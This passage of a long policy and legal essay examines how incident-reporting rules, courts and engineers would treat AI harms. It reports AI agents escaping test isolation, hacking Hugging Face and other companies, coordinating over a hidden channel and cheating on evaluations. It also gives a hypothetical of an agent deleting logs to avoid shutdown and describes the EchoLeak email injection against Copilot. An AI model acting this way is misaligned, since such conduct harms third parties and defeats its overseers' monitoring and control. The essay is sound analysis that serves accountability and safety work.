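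To make companies less reluctant to file, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Act legal doubts that this will always hold in practice, but compares the provision to EU data protection law, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to a penalty.

### California's "deceptive techniques"

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full:

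- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

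Under the statute, "catastrophic" applies only to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The first three kinds require actual harm and don't depend on anyone's motive, although whether access is "unauthorized" depends on permission.

Deception is the only one of the four that can require a company to report before anyone is harmed, because it requires no injury. But it makes intent relevant again, this time the model's. People usually use "deceive" only for someone who means to mislead, and the statute also requires that the model act "to subvert" the developer's controls.

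If an agent deletes the log of its own commands to free up disk space, the deletion is an accident, but if it does so because the log would have led the developer to shut it down, it has used a deceptive technique. The command is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the developer could read any reasoning the model wrote down, or check whether the agent deletes only logs that show it breaking a rule. Investigators use the same kinds of evidence to judge a person's intent, and the evidence has similar weaknesses there.

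A court could avoid the problem by reading "deceptive techniques" as a description of behavior. Sending a monitor a false report would then count as deceptive, whatever caused it. That reading is easier to apply, but by itself it would also cover ordinary errors, such as an agent wrongly reporting that its code had passed a test. The requirement that catastrophic risk increase would exclude most of these errors.

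The statute also exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so the exemption depends on what the developer meant the test to do. A test of hacking skills isn't obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer, so the developer might still have to report such deception if it happened during the test.

Sidhu and colleagues explain that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition. According to Fischer and Presta, Illinois's SB 315 uses essentially the same definition, and both laws take effect at the beginning of 2027 with a general deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. A shared definition makes the states' figures easier to compare. But a developer may have to report one incident to all three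 states, so adding their totals would count it three times.

Few incidents are likely to meet the definition. Several companies' models broke out of their test environments in 2026 and hacked other organizations, but Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met it. No federal law clearly requires companies to report these breakouts either.

### A cybersecurity rule with a question about malice

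The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators of essential and important services, such as energy, water and digital infrastructure, to report incidents that have severely disrupted their services or could do so. The duty does not apply to AI companies as such. The trigger is impact, and unlike the AI Act's definition, it includes some events that have not yet done harm.

The operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Article 23 of the directive requires the early warning to indicate, where applicable, whether the operator suspects "unlawful or malicious acts".

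An operator must report an incident even if no one has established a motive. It only has to state a suspicion about intent, which it can correct in later reports. This is a sensible way to record intent because if several operators suspect an attack on the same day, the authorities can warn others before anyone knows who is responsible.

But suspected malice is weaker evidence of actual malice now that agents sometimes break into networks by themselves. In the hypothetical case, the company whose network the office worker's agent entered would see someone probing for weaknesses and opening customer records. It would reasonably report a suspected attack, although nobody intended one. Unless the AI's provider found out and told the company, the company might repeat the mistake in its final report. Statistics from these reports should therefore separate suspected malice from established malice.

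NIS2 also affects how many incidents the AI Act's figures will include. Under the Commission's draft, AI systems that help run critical infrastructure need a report under Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights, because other EU laws already cover disruption. If such a system caused a blackout by mistake, the operator would file a cybersecurity report, and a count of AI reports would miss the incident. The provider would file an AI report if the system rationed electricity in a way that systematically cut off poorer districts.

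### What OpenAI reported in 2026

The breakouts were the first real test of the EU's rules. They also show why the legal duty to report doesn't depend on human intent. Nobody at these companies is known to have wanted their models to attack anyone, so a duty limited to malicious acts would not have covered any of the breakouts.

OpenAI did report the most serious case, the attack on Hugging Face, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably would not cover the attack, because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but future incidents may not be.

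OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers made it public in September, alleging that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI said it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report.

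Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes this as a failure to submit a report the Act required. That seems too definite, because if OpenAI's account is right, there was no harm to report. If the researchers are right but the attempt failed, it was a near miss, which the Act also leaves out. The duty would be much clearer if the agents had got in and done damage. Euractiv itself notes that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly.

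Companies were also slow to disclose incidents where no clear duty applied. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

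### From questions to formal cases

The Commission could seek information beyond what companies chose to file. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that it was already in talks with the two companies on July 31. In August it used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

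By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. A lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing such a request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own".

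In November the Commission asked for more information. Uuk's newsletter lists questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. The Commission evidently could not determine the number of incidents from the reports it had received.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal cases against both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, though some accounts already describe the matter as an investigation. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, according to Stanciuc.

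American states acted without using a reporting law. In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident, citing possible violations of consumer protection and privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed documents later that month, and California's did so on September 30, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Regulators can therefore get logs even when the reporting trigger is narrow, but they first have to learn of the incident some other way.

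### Models still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defense regardless of how severe the harm was, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and the break-ins occurred during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him as saying it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes a test as one its developer has put into service.

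The wording of the Act partly supports this argument. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, which depends on ideas such as placing something on the market. An unreleased model is not yet a product in that sense.

The Commission replies that these providers' duties apply throughout a model's life, which it told Soares runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, a provider has to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model long before selling it. People familiar with the planned cases told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

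The other reply depends on where the effects occur. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but could once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a lab. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The two replies partly conflict. If the duties apply from the start of training, the AI Office should not need to wait for an escape. If it has to wait, a company could run dangerous tests for months without breaking any rule the office would enforce. The argument from effects is more modest and easier to reconcile with a research exemption, since a break-in at another company is no longer just research. But it would make the law depend even more on outcomes, because if two companies ran the same careless test,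 only the one whose model reached a European network would be held responsible.

The courts have not settled the question. Their first chance to do so would probably come if a company appealed in a formal case.

### Confidential reports and public statistics

The Commission has not published the incident reports it receives, and outsiders disagree about which ones exist. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as an improvised forum. Hennis writes that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had reported the incident, but Euractiv wrote ten days later that it had not. Hennis adds that neither the Commission nor OpenAI has said when the report arrived, and that the Commission has not named the article it was filed under, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met a deadline.

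If the reports stay confidential, they will add almost nothing to public statistics. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor will still rely on journalists, independent researchers and the companies' own announcements for information about these events. The reports could still help the AI Office notice a pattern across several companies, which was one of the Commission's aims, but researchers could not use them to find out what share of incidents the public databases miss.

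Publishing the number of reports would not show how many incidents had occurred. Under the Code, a provider may combine several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. It must also send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, so an incident that took ten weeks to resolve could produce four documents. Act legal suggests that the Commission's template should have a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, even the AI Office might find it hard to count incidents from its own files.

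The Commission could avoid these problems by publishing a yearly count of incidents, divided by type of harm and by cause (an attack, another kind of misuse, the model acting on its own, or unknown). It could leave out company names and descriptions of security flaws. This would be the first public count to combine a fixed legal threshold with evidence from providers' logs.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report, starting in 2027, with anonymized and combined information about critical safety incidents. But the law defines these incidents so narrowly that the first report could contain very few or none. Dempsey cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behavior by leading companies' AI, so a report with no incidents would mean only that none had met the state's definition.

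## What courts need to assign liability

A court deciding who should go to prison or pay damages usually has to consider someone's state of mind, whereas a regulator can demand an incident report without knowing what anyone intended. Whose state of mind the court considers depends on the kind of case.

In a criminal trial, prosecutors must prove what the accused intended or knew. In a negligence suit against a provider, the main issue is what the provider should have foreseen, whatever the user intended. In a product liability suit, the injured person must show that the product was unsafe for its foreseeable use, but doesn't have to prove anyone's intent.

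### One break-in in three kinds of case

Suppose the company in the hypothetical break-in is a hospital. In all four versions, the agent garbles a prescription as it opens the file, and a patient takes the wrong dose. Prosecutors consider charging the user, and the patient sues the agent's provider.

| User | Is the user guilty of unlawful access? | Was the provider negligent? | Was the agent defective? |
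|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Yes | Yes, if it should have expected such a lie and guarded against it | Yes, if people could expect an agent to demand better proof of permission |
| Authorized tester | No, she had permission | Yes, if careful testing would have revealed that the agent garbles records | Probably, because it damaged data during ordinary use |
| Student | Yes, he knew that he had passed the limit | Yes, if it should have expected users to overstep and did nothing about it | Yes, if people could expect the agent to stay on the permitted machine |
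| Office worker | No, she didn't know that the agent would break in | Probably, especially if tests had shown this behavior | Very probably, because a harmless request led to a break-in |

The student is guilty because hacking laws don't always require intent to harm. California's Penal Code section 502, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" gets into a computer system. He might get a lighter sentence because he acted out of curiosity.

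California's basic negligence rule makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. When the user is a criminal, the provider will probably argue that the crime broke the chain of causation between its own carelessness and the injury. Courts tend to accept this argument if nobody could have expected the crime, and to reject it if the crime was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. A hotel that leaves its master keys on the front desk, for example, can't escape liability by blaming the thief. A company selling an agent that can break into networks should likewise expect intruders to lie about their purpose, so the criminal's intent doesn't by itself excuse the provider. The provider could still win by showing that it took reasonable precautions and that the lie was unusually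 convincing.

The patient's product liability claim depends mostly on what the agent did, so a record of its behavior would supply much of the evidence. But American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product or a service, so a patient there might have to sue for negligence instead. The behavioral record would be of little use to the prosecutor, because the criminal's and the tester's entries would be identical.

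A provider can also face a criminal investigation. Florida's attorney general has opened one into OpenAI (Rinkerman, 2026). To convict a company of a crime that requires knowledge, prosecutors generally have to show what its employees knew. A user's chat history is poor evidence of that unless an employee read it.

### The EU's rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from December 9. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Lawyers will probably argue about which date counts for a chatbot that has been online for years but gets a new model every few months.

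Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after release, and any cybersecurity requirements. Claimants don't have to prove that the maker was careless.

Only human beings can claim under these rules, and only for certain kinds of damage:

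- death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for professional purposes;
- destroyed or corrupted data that the owner did not use for professional purposes.

The patient could therefore claim for the wrong dose, but the hospital could not claim for its garbled records. SaaStr could not have claimed for its deleted database under these rules, nor could the Hong Kong company that lost HK$200 million to a deepfake. National law may give such companies other ways to sue.

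The rules on evidence may matter more than the definition of a defect. If a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. In the hospital case, the patient could ask for the log of the agent's commands, and if the provider withheld it despite a court order, the court would presume that the product was defective.

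Manufacturers are usually not liable for defects that arose after a product went on sale. That exemption doesn't cover software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control, and the ability to supply updates counts as control. A provider that runs a model on its own servers therefore stays responsible for the model while it is in service. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also becomes a manufacturer, which could apply to a company that retrains a downloaded model.

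Gori, the Brussels researcher, told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He questioned whether saying "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough, or whether someone should examine what the provider did to prevent it. The Directive's exemptions don't mention the maker's will. The closest one excuses a maker that proves it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A company whose unreleased model escaped from a test might use that exemption even if the test was careless, but a company that had released the model could not.

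### California's limit on blaming the AI

In the office worker's case, the provider might argue that the agent broke in on its own and that nobody at the company did anything wrong. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted" and says it took effect on January 1, 2026.

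The ban also applies to people who merely use AI. If the patient sued the office worker, the worker could not argue that the agent had acted alone, but she could show that she had used it with ordinary care. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, explains that AB 316 covers only civil defendants, so the worker could still argue that the agent had acted alone if prosecutors charged her with hacking. Krell, who wrote the bill, mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

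Defendants keep their other defenses, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to AGORA, a catalog of AI laws, they can also present evidence that other people or organizations were partly at fault. A provider can no longer argue that it isn't responsible because the agent did it, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. In a negligence case, the foreseeability argument might succeed on the same facts that used to support the other one.

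The change still matters because plaintiffs can answer the second argument with evidence. If agents from several companies had already broken into networks after harmless requests, the patient's lawyer could show the court those incidents. That evidence would be largely irrelevant if the agent's autonomy were a complete defense.

### The suits over Hugging Face

AB 316 had an early test in September 2026, when the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 of them joined the attack, looking for data that would raise their test scores. It also alleges that OpenAI tested the agents without the classifiers meant to stop dangerous hacking.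 LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents to access computers without authorization, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face is not a party to it.

LASST relies on section 502, so it must show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". AB 316 removes one of OpenAI's defenses, but the plaintiff must still prove every element of the violation. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the company says it learned of the attack from the victim. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the group's claim that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards. Even if that is true, knowing that agents are out of control is different from knowing that they are inside a particular company's servers, and sounds more like recklessness under the Model Penal Code.

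OpenAI could also object that AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff". The agents didn't hack LASST. Its claimed injury is the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the attack.

California's suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16, avoids most of these difficulties. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing, and neither claim requires proof that OpenAI knew its agents were inside Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it was testing, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

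That figure is a count of model behavior, and the state is using it as evidence about the company's state of mind. But the dates matter as much as the total, because only the losses of control that OpenAI knew about, or should have noticed, before the July attack could have warned it.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab faces. That may be a fair complaint about enforcement, but it also makes the attack harder to describe as unforeseeable.

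### Misuse as a defense

Calling an incident "misuse" can reduce what a company owes in court, even though the word sounds like a neutral description in a database. The best-known example is the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*.

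In a filing that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed the harm, at least in part, on the boy's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, Futurism reported. These terms support different arguments. If the use was unforeseeable, the product may not have been defective. If it was unauthorized, the boy broke the terms of service. If his conduct only contributed to the harm, a jury could reduce the award without rejecting the claim. Defense lawyers routinely list every argument they might need, so the filing doesn't show which ones OpenAI will try to prove.

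According to Carrier Management (2025), the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The two sides disagree about what the product was for and how it should have responded to him. Neither says he meant to hurt anyone else. A database that copied "misuse" from OpenAI's filing into its intent field would put a suicidal teenager in the same category as people who use AI to commit fraud.

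No court is known to have ruled on the defense in his case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one court handles the shared legal questions and exchange of evidence. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that families were still fighting there over whether the law can hold the company responsible. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more suits, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs, all from a single week in October.

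The effect of the defense depends on who misused the product. California's negligence rule makes an exception for injuries that people bring on themselves, willfully or through carelessness. The EU's Directive also lets courts reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party's act contributed. Suppose a defective chatbot causes a €1 million loss and a court finds that misuse was 40% responsible. The court could cut the award to €600,000 if the injured person misused the chatbot, but the company would owe the full €1 million if someone else did. The company's terms of service could not reduce that amount, because the Directive bars contracts from limiting what a company owes an injured person.

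The cases in San Francisco include a murder-suicide, in which the first person killed did not choose to die. A European award would depend on whether the misuser and the victim were the same person, and an incident record labeled only "misuse" would omit that fact.

### Who should apply the label

Critics can reasonably argue that a provider shouldn't classify its own incidents as misuse, because the label shifts blame to the user and the company may later need that in court. An employee who writes "misuse" in an incident report might be sincere. But if a criminal used a flimsy pretext to get past an AI agent's safeguards, "misuse" and "safeguard failure" would both be accurate, and the company's lawyers would have good reason to prefer "misuse".

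There is a strong argument for making the provider supply evidence, since only the provider has the logs, and an outside editor with two news articles can't tell whether the hospital's intruder lied to the agent. But that doesn't mean the provider should choose the label. Under the Directive, the company already has to produce the relevant evidence, while the court decides what it shows. Withholding evidence counts against the company.

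The reply also exaggerates how much providers know and how little others do. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, although the agents were running on OpenAI's systems. Families sometimes have copies of the conversations. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. But families can't see whether the company's systems flagged those sessions or what its staff did next.

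Even when companies hold the evidence, outsiders may struggle to get it. California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. This is one side's account of a dispute, but if it is right, letting a provider classify incidents because it has the logs would reward it for withholding them.

Plaintiffs also have an interest in how an incident is described. A family's lawyer has good reason to call a case a product defect, and Bonta objects in his complaint to the term "rogue" AI because it makes the attack seem like nobody's fault. An incident database shouldn't adopt either side's description as its own finding. It could record "provider alleges misuse by the user" and "family alleges defective design", with the date of each claim, and keep a separate field for an independent editor's judgment.

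Publishing a case of misuse makes the next similar one foreseeable, so the label may help the company against the first victim's claim but hurt it against the next victim's. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to publish fewer cases, which would be worse for everyone else than a biased label.

### What a database entry could prove

A database's intent label would be very weak evidence of what a user meant. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. A label based on a newspaper's account of a police statement is several steps removed from anyone who saw the events, and the opposing lawyer can't test it by cross-examination. A label chosen by a language model has the same problem, because lawyers can't question the model under oath about its reasons. Many European judges have more freedom to consider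 such material, but they would have the same reasons to distrust it. In either system, a lawyer would do better to use the database to find the original logs and witnesses.

An entry is more useful as evidence of notice, meaning that the provider knew or should have known about a danger. The entry doesn't have to be entirely accurate for this purpose. If a public incident database had described three agents deleting live databases before a fourth did so, a plaintiff could argue that a careful provider would have investigated, even if one of the three reports later proved exaggerated.

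The plaintiff would also have to show that the earlier incidents were similar enough to count as a warning. Labels for model behavior are usually better for showing similarity than labels for intent. The deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS would share a behavior label, whereas two incidents labeled "unintentional" might have nothing else in common. Intent matters more when the danger is deception by users, because a provider that has seen many false claims of authorization has been warned that users lie about it.

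A database entry can't serve as notice before it is published, and many databases add events years after they happen. The AI Incident Database's 2026 additions include a wrongful arrest from 2021. A provider sued over a similar arrest in 2023 could not have learned of the earlier one from that entry, although it might have read the original news story. A court therefore needs each record to show the dates of the event, the entry's publication and any later changes to its labels.

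## What engineers need to prevent a repeat

To prevent another wrong dose, engineers need to know exactly how the patient's prescription was garbled, though a court can decide who pays without that detail. The agent may have misread the file, or the tool that saved the file may have changed a number, and fixing one problem wouldn't fix the other. Engineers couldn't tell the two apart from a record of intent, which would list either as unintentional, or from a record of harm, which would list either as an injury.

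Labels for technical failures can also be too broad. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misidentified stop sign. A taxonomy might give both the same harm and the same cause, such as "distribution shift" (conditions that differed from those in training). But engineers would have to improve how the car detects braking to prevent the first accident and how it reads signs to prevent the second.

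### Causes in the system, the setting and the agent's behavior

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework that traces an agent incident through a chain of causes. They divide the causes into three kinds:

- System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data, the feedback and methods used in training, the developer's standing instructions, and the "scaffolding", or code that connects the model to its tools.
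- Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as a vague task, a tool with too much access, or a web page with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors come last in the chain. The agent fails to notice something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out its choice badly.

Ezell and colleagues use the last term for observable flaws in an agent's output or behavior, and say it doesn't imply a human-like mental state.

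They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability that let a crafted email make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. The last column matches the missing evidence they list to each kind of cause.

| Kind of cause | What public sources show | What they leave open | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding neither filtered out the instructions nor blocked the leak | How the filters worked | Documentation and change logs |
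| Contextual | Copilot could read an inbox to which outsiders could send instructions | Which emails would succeed | The email and the prompts that Copilot received |
| Cognitive | Copilot followed the instructions | Whether it mistook them for the user's request, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway | The model's reasoning traces |

The two possibilities in the last row probably need different repairs. If Copilot couldn't distinguish the email from the user's request, engineers could mark more clearly where each piece of text came from. If it could distinguish them and still complied, they would have to train it to refuse. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, but outsiders need the missing evidence to judge how complete the repair is.

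The sender's intent does not affect this analysis. Researchers found EchoLeak and reported it, but Microsoft would have needed the same patch if a criminal had sent the email.

An investigator using the framework needs logs of all inputs and outputs of the model and its scaffolding, system documentation, and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report give the exact model version, the tools involved and a redacted log. The provider should keep the complete logs in case an investigator asks for them. In their scheme, reasoning traces and records of the agent's actions help identify all three kinds of cause, while the user's prompts help identify only contextual factors. An entry that describes only what the user wanted would therefore leave out most of what engineers need.

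Some of these logs will be deleted before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies. This is a sensible compromise with privacy, but it preserves better evidence about known abusers than about accidents discovered two months later. Providers could reduce this gap by keeping logs longer for agents with risky tools or tasks, as Ezell and colleagues suggest, even when no one suspects the user.

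### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation investigators have used a similar chain of causes for decades. Their Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, one of the models for the agent framework, has four levels: organizational influences, unsafe supervision, the conditions that lead to an unsafe act, and the unsafe act itself. The lowest level records a kind of intent, since it separates errors from deliberate rule violations, but the other three don't depend on that distinction. Whether a pilot forgets a checklist or skips it on purpose, the airline may be allowing too little time between flights, and if so, it should correct its schedule.

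Intent matters more for deciding who handles a case. NASA has run a confidential aviation reporting system since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send their reports to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can penalize them. If a pilot breaks a rule inadvertently and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, but this waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. When a crash appears to be a deliberate crime, the FBI can take over the lead from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.

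Protection of this kind can greatly increase the number of reports. Denmark introduced it for air traffic controllers in 2001, and their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The danger can't have risen 60-fold in that time, so most of the increase must have come from controllers reporting events they would previously have kept to themselves. Engineers had far more cases to learn from, but could no longer compare the totals with those of earlier years. People running an AI incident database should expect the same break in their figures if they begin offering confidentiality. Denmark's experience alone also doesn't prove that more reports led to fewer accidents.

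AI companies have borrowed part of this approach. Anthropic investigated its 2026 break-ins in the spirit of a "blameless postmortem", a review that looks for causes rather than people to blame, and planned its repairs as if it alone were responsible. But pilots report to an outside body, while AI companies usually investigate themselves. In an article quoted by Common Dreams, two experts say no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the facts of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. As far as they know, everyone who examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, as plane crash investigators can.

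Two outside groups, METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behavior) and Redwood Research (an AI safety organization), examined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that their agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. Engineers elsewhere would especially want an independent assessment of the repairs.

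### Three disclosures and no attacker

The 2026 break-ins are hard to classify under any scheme because they caused harm without an attacker. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test of hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the test's solutions. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

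On July 30, after reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins. The company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the testing contractor, Irregular, had left access open. On September 18, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular ran this test too, and that the fictional company Gemini was supposed to attack shared its name with a real one.

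People had asked the models to hack, but only inside a test. The companies disagree about whether the models did anything wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) quotes a Google vice president saying that Gemini "acted appropriately" because it stopped each time. Anthropic judged that the lengths one of its models went to "fall short of ideal behavior", even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

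The table shows how several schemes would classify these events. The OECD values come from its entry on Anthropic's disclosure, and the others come from applying each scheme's rules to the published facts.

| Scheme | Classification | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's mechanisms | AI failure, failure of human oversight, or both | If Gemini acted appropriately, only the people running the test failed |
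| MIT causal taxonomy | Caused by AI; intentional or unintentional | The answer depends on which outcome the coder has in mind |
| OECD monitor | Incident | The explanation refers to both a "misconfiguration" and the system's "use" |
| Agent Incident Registry | Safety failure; the agent acted; no adversary | The label doesn't show whether the model took the target for a simulation |
| Companies' threat reports | Not covered | Nobody was abusing the product |

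Hoffmann's mechanisms are the most useful of these to engineers because they at least separate a faulty model from faulty supervision. In the Anthropic and Google cases, the open internet access was a human mistake. OpenAI's case involved both kinds of failure, since its models broke through the isolation and its monitors weren't watching the tests.

MIT's taxonomy classifies an expected outcome as intentional. When Claude attacked a company it took to be simulated, breaking in was expected but harming a real company was not. A coder could therefore justify labeling the same run either "intentional" or "unintentional".

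News coverage would not make the choice easier. Kahn and Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models hacked Hugging Face "in order to cheat on an evaluation". A day later, the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reported that they had "accidentally hacked" the company. The MIT field follows the source's account, so the label could depend on which article the coder read.

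The OECD's monitor doesn't need to determine intent, but it can classify harm inconsistently. Its entry on Anthropic treats the unauthorized access as direct harm to property. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) is labeled a hazard on the grounds that no realized harm is described, although its summary refers to incidents that "led to cybersecurity breaches".

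### What the engineers changed

An engineer couldn't have learned what to repair from any of these labels. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) comes much closer to providing that information. Its findings fit the categories of Ezell and colleagues fairly well, although it doesn't use them.

| Kind of cause | Finding | Change |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training had reinforced increasingly complex cheating | Automated graders that also assess how an agent completed its task |
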